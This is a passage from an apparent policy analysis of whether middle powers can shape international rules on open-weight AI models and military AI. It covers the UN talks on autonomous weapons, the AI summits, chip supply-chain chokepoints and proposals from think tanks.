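Some of these remedies would restrict open weights, and critics argue that this would make the world less safe and smaller states less independent. Much of the public debate is about banning all open-weight models or only Chinese ones. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement such a ban. A government could forbid companies to publish or use certain weights, but it could not recall existing copies.

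The safety argument for open models is that defenders, researchers and small testing bodies need them. An industry letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Microsoft and other technology companies have a commercial interest in this conclusion. It is still partly right, because a bank that was cut off from closed models in June 2026 could still have used a downloaded one.

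Gomes adds that restrictions can make users harder to monitor. People who lose access to a monitored service may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or tools that their employers forbid. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a 2025 survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that staff used prohibited AI tools. This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but it does not measure what happens when developers stop publishing weights. Outsiders already cannot monitor a state that runs models on its own closed network, so restricting future weights could hardly make its use less visible.

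Smaller states' strongest objection to a ban on open weights is that it would reduce their independence. The large public cloud providers have data centres in only 39 countries and offer AI chips in 30 of them, according to research that Gomes cites. Elsewhere, a government that uses a closed model generally has to send its data abroad. Stanford FSI describes a possible "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, which would let middle powers depend less on both the United States and China if they agreed on standards and bought together. A ban would remove the open models that this stack depends on.

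However, open weights do not make a state fully independent. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares them to Huawei's telecoms business, arguing that Chinese companies give away the model and then sell related products and services. A state that downloads Kimi can keep its copy for good, but it may still rely on Chinese cloud services, tools and later versions. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that Europe will get the sovereignty benefits of open models only if it also invests in safety infrastructure and standards.

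A ban on open-weight models by the United States alone would probably achieve little. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes banning Chinese models, arguing that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. Just Security doubts that ending American open-weight development would slow China. Ending it would also leave a hostile ministry with almost the same options, since the strongest models it can download are Chinese.

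Both sides too often treat open weights as one category. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times as large as others. Most of what smaller states want from open weights, such as translation, public services and help for doctors, does not require the strongest models. Restricting only the most capable new models would harm these states much less than a general ban.

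Such a restriction could also be temporary. Developers might publish a model with strong hacking skills six months after defenders everywhere got access to it, or later if the flaws it had found were still widespread. States would still get the weights, but later. A delay helps with hacking because software defences can catch up with a known capability. It helps much less with biology because a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous, so a developer would have to leave that knowledge out of the weights or never publish the model.

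## What leverage do these states have over international AI rules?

A worldwide limit on open-weight models or military AI would need the agreement of many governments, and nearly all governments lack frontier compute. Those without it have four kinds of leverage: votes, access to their markets, control of parts of the chip supply chain, and technical credibility. Each has changed the behavior of a company or another government, but none has yet produced a binding worldwide limit on either open weights or military AI.

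### Votes

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). That autumn, its disarmament committee had backed a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The US had supported a similar resolution in 2024, but objected that this one could lead to a system of global governance. A resolution on AI in nuclear command had much weaker support, with 115 votes in favour, 8 against and 44 abstentions.

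General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, but they can put a subject on the agenda. The one on military AI led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in 2026. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They did not agree on any.

A yes vote commits a government to little, so it is a poor guide to what that government will accept. India voted for the 2025 resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI, but *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), from its Permanent Mission to the UN, rejected any obligations under human rights law in armed conflict. In another statement, the mission supported a "politically binding" instrument on autonomous weapons, which is weaker than a treaty, and warned against stigmatising the technology.

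### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The talks began in 2014. According to Just Security, only the treaty's 128 parties can vote, and decisions need consensus, so any one party can block them.

States without frontier compute did much of the work of turning these discussions into a draft. In 2023 the parties asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group, wrote a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. France and Germany joined the statement but Britain did not, which Article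 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticizes. A year later more than 70 countries agreed that the text was sufficient, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on September 5, 2026, all 128 parties accepted a text that defines these weapons.

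A conference in Geneva from November 16 to 21 had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Lex International, which funds work on the issue, also lists India as a main opponent. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Russia and the United States argue existing law is enough.

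Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the EU's speaking rights, so delegates spent the week in informal meetings. Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) attributes this account to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official. After a night of talks, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They avoided the word "negotiate" and, at Russia's insistence, dropped "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference president said the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

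The states that wanted rules have made some progress, since even Russia and the United States have now agreed to help draft an instrument. But either country can still block it, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding. A binding version would cover drones like Russia's V2U, regardless of their software's licence, but probably not a language model that advises a headquarters. It also would not bind Iran or North Korea, which have not joined the CCW.

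If the talks fail, the states that want a treaty could write one elsewhere. When CCW members failed to agree on cluster munitions in 2006, Norway started separate talks, known as the Oslo Process, which produced a treaty in less than two years. More than 100 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Ukraine did not, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Rauf thinks a similar process for autonomous weapons depends on what happens in the next two years and on whether the majority has the political will to leave the CCW.

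The General Assembly could also adopt a treaty by majority vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* suggests there are enough votes to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons the same way, though some of those states might not vote for a treaty. Such a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, but it could put pressure on the rest, for example by making manufacturers in member states unwilling to supply parts for banned weapons.

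### Summits, the UN panel and the Manchester Compact

The Netherlands also started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover more than weapons that choose their own targets. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. The signatories included France, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine, according to Capacity. The declaration is non-binding, but BTW Media reports that the United States and China declined to sign. Israel and Russia also refused, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

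About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the vaguer document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. Support fell when the principles became more specific. The Dutch defence minister, quoted in Digital Pakistan, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which countries want responsible use but fear falling behind Russia and China.

In August 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses the evidence but doesn't recommend policies, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Dialogue's subjects include open models, but neither body's mandate covers military AI. The panel could still affect military risk indirectly, because evidence on whether a model can attack a hospital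 network applies equally when an army uses the model.

A separate series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits gave more attention to economic benefits. Franklin (2026), who wants middle powers to cooperate on AI safety, cites criticism that the Paris summit of February 2025 was boosterism. According to The Tribune, more than 100 countries took part in the New Delhi summit of February 2026, which stressed wider access to AI, especially for developing countries. Wider access is a reason to support open-weight models rather than limit them.

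Britain hopes to return to the subject of AI safety in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on November 30, 2026, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. A G20 agreement would be influential because the group includes the United States, China, Russia and India, but the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not treaties. Israel, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea are not members.

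| Forum | Open weights | Military use | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW talks | Only as part of a weapon | Autonomous weapons | Undecided |
| REAIM | Not a separate subject | Yes | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | A subject for discussion | Excluded | None |
| AI summits | Wider access, no limits | Not a main subject | None |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Not among the four announced subjects | Not among the four announced subjects | Probably none |

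### Access to markets

A state where a company has many customers can make the company change a product by threatening to block it. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

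In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority took action against DeepSeek, whose app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights. Control over market access therefore gives a state much less leverage over open-weight models than over paid services. A company that gives a model away has fewer sales to lose, and users can get copies from others.

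The European Union has more market power than Italy alone. Brookings acknowledges that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. But the US government can retaliate on their behalf. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. A government that demanded costly safety changes from American AI companies could expect similar pressure.

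### Chokepoints in the supply chain

The United States and China also depend on other countries for parts of the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and German companies supply the machines' optics. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Japan supplies materials and equipment to chip factories, and Taiwan manufactures most of the most advanced chips.

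The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. This is the most important documented use of a chokepoint in AI, but it followed American pressure and served American policy. The US also claims authority over some foreign equipment made with American technology, so the Dutch government doesn't have sole control of the chokepoint.

Japan is a clearer example of a state using a chokepoint for its own purposes. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it restricted exports to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and displays. South Korean companies found other suppliers and increased domestic production, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Threatening supply can therefore speed up the search for alternatives, though ASML's machines are far harder to replace than these materials.

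How quickly a cut-off takes effect depends on the product. Chip factories could keep using their existing lithography machines while maintenance and spare parts lasted, so a ban on new ones would mainly limit growth. A halt in memory exports would reduce the supply of new AI chips much sooner, but would also deprive South Korean companies of some of their best customers. Neither would affect the millions of AI chips already in data centres or the models that people have already downloaded.

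Energy is a weaker chokepoint, but it is becoming more valuable. Chatham House argues that it may give middle powers their greatest potential leverage in building sovereign AI, because power supply could become the main limit on AI by 2030. The Gulf states already offer cheap energy and capital in return for chips, but their partners can also set conditions. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The deal gave the Emirates access to technology, but no say over how American companies train their models.

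Minerals can also give states leverage, but the best recent example is China. Franklin thinks American fear of China's rare earth restrictions helped persuade Washington to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. States such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, have less leverage over AI because cobalt goes mainly into batteries and alloys.

Brookings argues that middle powers should not use their chokepoints to apply pressure at all, and sees mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides. If they did, Washington could respond with new licence conditions on chips, stricter cloud contract terms, tariffs, or pressure through security ties. South Korea and Japan rely on the US for defence, so they risk losing more than chip sales.

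### Technical credibility

A state can also gain influence when other governments trust its tests. Britain's AISI had access to Claude Mythos Preview when most governments did not, and published its evaluation in April 2026. The results gave other countries evidence they could not have produced themselves. Singapore has led parts of joint tests despite its small size, so this kind of influence doesn't require frontier compute.

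Even trusted tests may not change a developer's decisions. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 could attack weakly defended networks, and Moonshot published the weights anyway. The company removed some hacking material from its next model's training data, but there is no public evidence that it did so because of the test. Governments can also withhold support from the science. Franklin notes that the US declined to back the 2026 edition of the international AI safety report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit.

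### Should these states try to steer the frontier?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues that attempts to control American and Chinese developers from outside mostly fail. If European rules become too burdensome, companies can ask the US government to intervene. He thinks Europe's privacy law succeeded because officials developed it before the subject attracted much political attention. AI already has that attention, so governments in Washington and elsewhere resist AI rules sooner.

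Leicht also thinks the effort does damage, because it lets American opponents dismiss safety as a European idea and uses middle powers' scarce influence on a global cause. He wants their safety experts to work on national problems instead, such as defending against misuse and dealing with the loss of jobs and revenue to American AI companies. He warns that middle powers that neglect these problems may become desperate enough to start conflicts or try to halt AI development.

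Franklin takes the opposite view. He wants middle powers to set mandatory rules, including incident reporting, for every model used in their territory, and to build channels for discussing AI emergencies. He thinks Europe's rift with Washington makes China more willing to listen to European governments, and that rules China accepts could attract a later American administration. He admits this depends on a good deal of hope.

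Leicht's criticism is persuasive about frontier training, which outsiders have little power to change, but less so about rules for these states' own conduct. India can limit autonomous weapons, and Kenya can test a hospital's AI model, without any influence over a frontier developer. Much of the risk in war and cyber operations depends on such decisions, so these states can reduce it.

Leicht has since proposed a more ambitious plan, in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, for allied democracies to build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. The annual cost of $125 billion is less than a fifth of the more than $700 billion that Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026. The plan could protect the allies from being cut off, but it would add another competitor to the race. Leicht had earlier called European frontier development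 economically unwise. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommended a cheaper plan, that middle powers compete to make the best use of frontier AI in their governments and economies.

Another proposal, from Forethought, is for middle powers to help the United States compete with China in return for continued access to frontier AI and new military technology. Forethought acknowledges that this bargain would be hard to enforce. A country such as Britain could do little if the United States won and then stopped honouring it.

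**Coordination on cyber crises.** Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) sees more room for cooperation. Published on June 3, it argues that the alarm over Mythos had opened a rare window, because governments could see the threat and companies were willing to cooperate. It recommends three measures:

- using the international network of testing bodies to share warnings and support rapid response teams across borders;
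- bargaining as a group with AI companies, which want trust and stable systems;
- preparing emergency channels through countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and Britain.

Less than two weeks later, a US government order cut off foreign access to Mythos. The companies' goodwill could not protect allies from that decision, and the testing network was not designed for political action. But a shared warning system would be useful even to countries without access to the best models, and it wouldn't require the US to give anything up. That makes it the most practical proposal considered here, though it would do little about military use.

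*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), bases strategy on four scenarios. These depend on the speed of progress at the frontier and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

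In Chokepoint World, a few companies have systems that nobody can copy, and the US has the means and motive to restrict them. A middle power's best hope may then be to control something the US needs. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think such chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, especially those that most threaten middle powers.

A state may be in more than one of these worlds at once, depending on the task. Progress is fast, and the best open models are close enough to the frontier that the gap hardly matters for translation or office work. But Kimi K3 was far behind the leading closed models at building browser attacks in July 2026, so a ministry defending its network from such attacks would face a large gap.

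The scenarios are more useful for working out how to gain access than how to prevent catastrophe. A government that uses its chokepoint to secure access for its own companies has less leverage left to demand safety limits. It also has a reason to promote strong open-weight models, which keep its gap with frontier states small but give hostile states the same capabilities.

**A coalition against superintelligence.** Other proposals would use all this leverage to stop the most dangerous development. The reasoning, given in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, is that once AI automates AI research, the leader's advantage keeps growing until its systems could give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. If that is right, middle powers should act while the United States and China still need their machines, materials and markets.

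The campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI have published a plan for such a coalition. According to Leicht, the plan includes threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He credits the groups with honesty about what a coalition would require, but considers the plan unworkable because members would have no way to back out and would gain a great deal by defecting. The Netherlands could stop sales of the most advanced lithography machines on its own, but it would need a coalition to share the burden of American retaliation, and each partner would be tempted to make a separate deal.

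Sabotage between allies could start a serious crisis. But Leicht concedes that states with a strong position in the chip supply chain have real leverage, even if using it would be "economically suicidal". If a government believed that superintelligence was close and likely to kill its citizens, economic ruin might no longer deter it.

### The same leverage can block limits

Of the five states that voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI, only the United States has frontier compute. Russia used the CCW's consensus rule to weaken the November decision. Friendly states may also resist limits on weapons they need. Ukraine signed the REAIM declaration, but a treaty that required a constant link between drone and operator would make its drones easier to jam. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they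 feared Russia.

The obstacles to regulating open-weight models come from states that otherwise favour strict rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act with codes of conduct. France and Germany had their own developers to protect, including Mistral. The final Act kept binding duties but exempted many open models from some of them.

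Governments that download models also have an interest in keeping them available. Chatham House judges that middle powers are significantly better off relying on foreign open-source models than on closed ones, though they still depend on others. A Brazilian minister could therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons but oppose any restriction on the open-weight models that Brazil's public services use. The large majority for rules on weapons is not evidence that most states would support limits on open weights.

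A limit on only the most capable new models might win more support, especially if rich states offered poorer ones guaranteed access to safer models in return for their votes.

### Who gets a seat

Many poorer states object that others make the rules for them. In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, took part in none. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026), written from a Latin American perspective, complains that the United States uses access to chips and data centres to pressure other countries. Countries such as Brazil, Mexico and South Africa are developing their own strategies, but attention to the two leading powers obscures this.

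States are also excluded in more ordinary ways. About a third of UN members have not joined the CCW, so they cannot vote on its rules. A small foreign ministry may have one diplomat in Geneva to follow weapons, trade and AI, while a large one sends lawyers and engineers. Kenya belongs to the network of testing bodies, but other members have run the models in the network's joint tests.

States with no say in the rules have less reason to follow them, and both leading powers are competing for their support. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Pax Silica, the American alternative for supply chains, has 24 signatories. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter warning governments that signing the Pax Silica declaration is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with US expectations. Kazakhstan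 has joined both groups. If Washington sends the letter and enforces it, countries like Kazakhstan will have to choose between the two, and middle powers that want to form their own group may have to ask whether the warning also applies to them.
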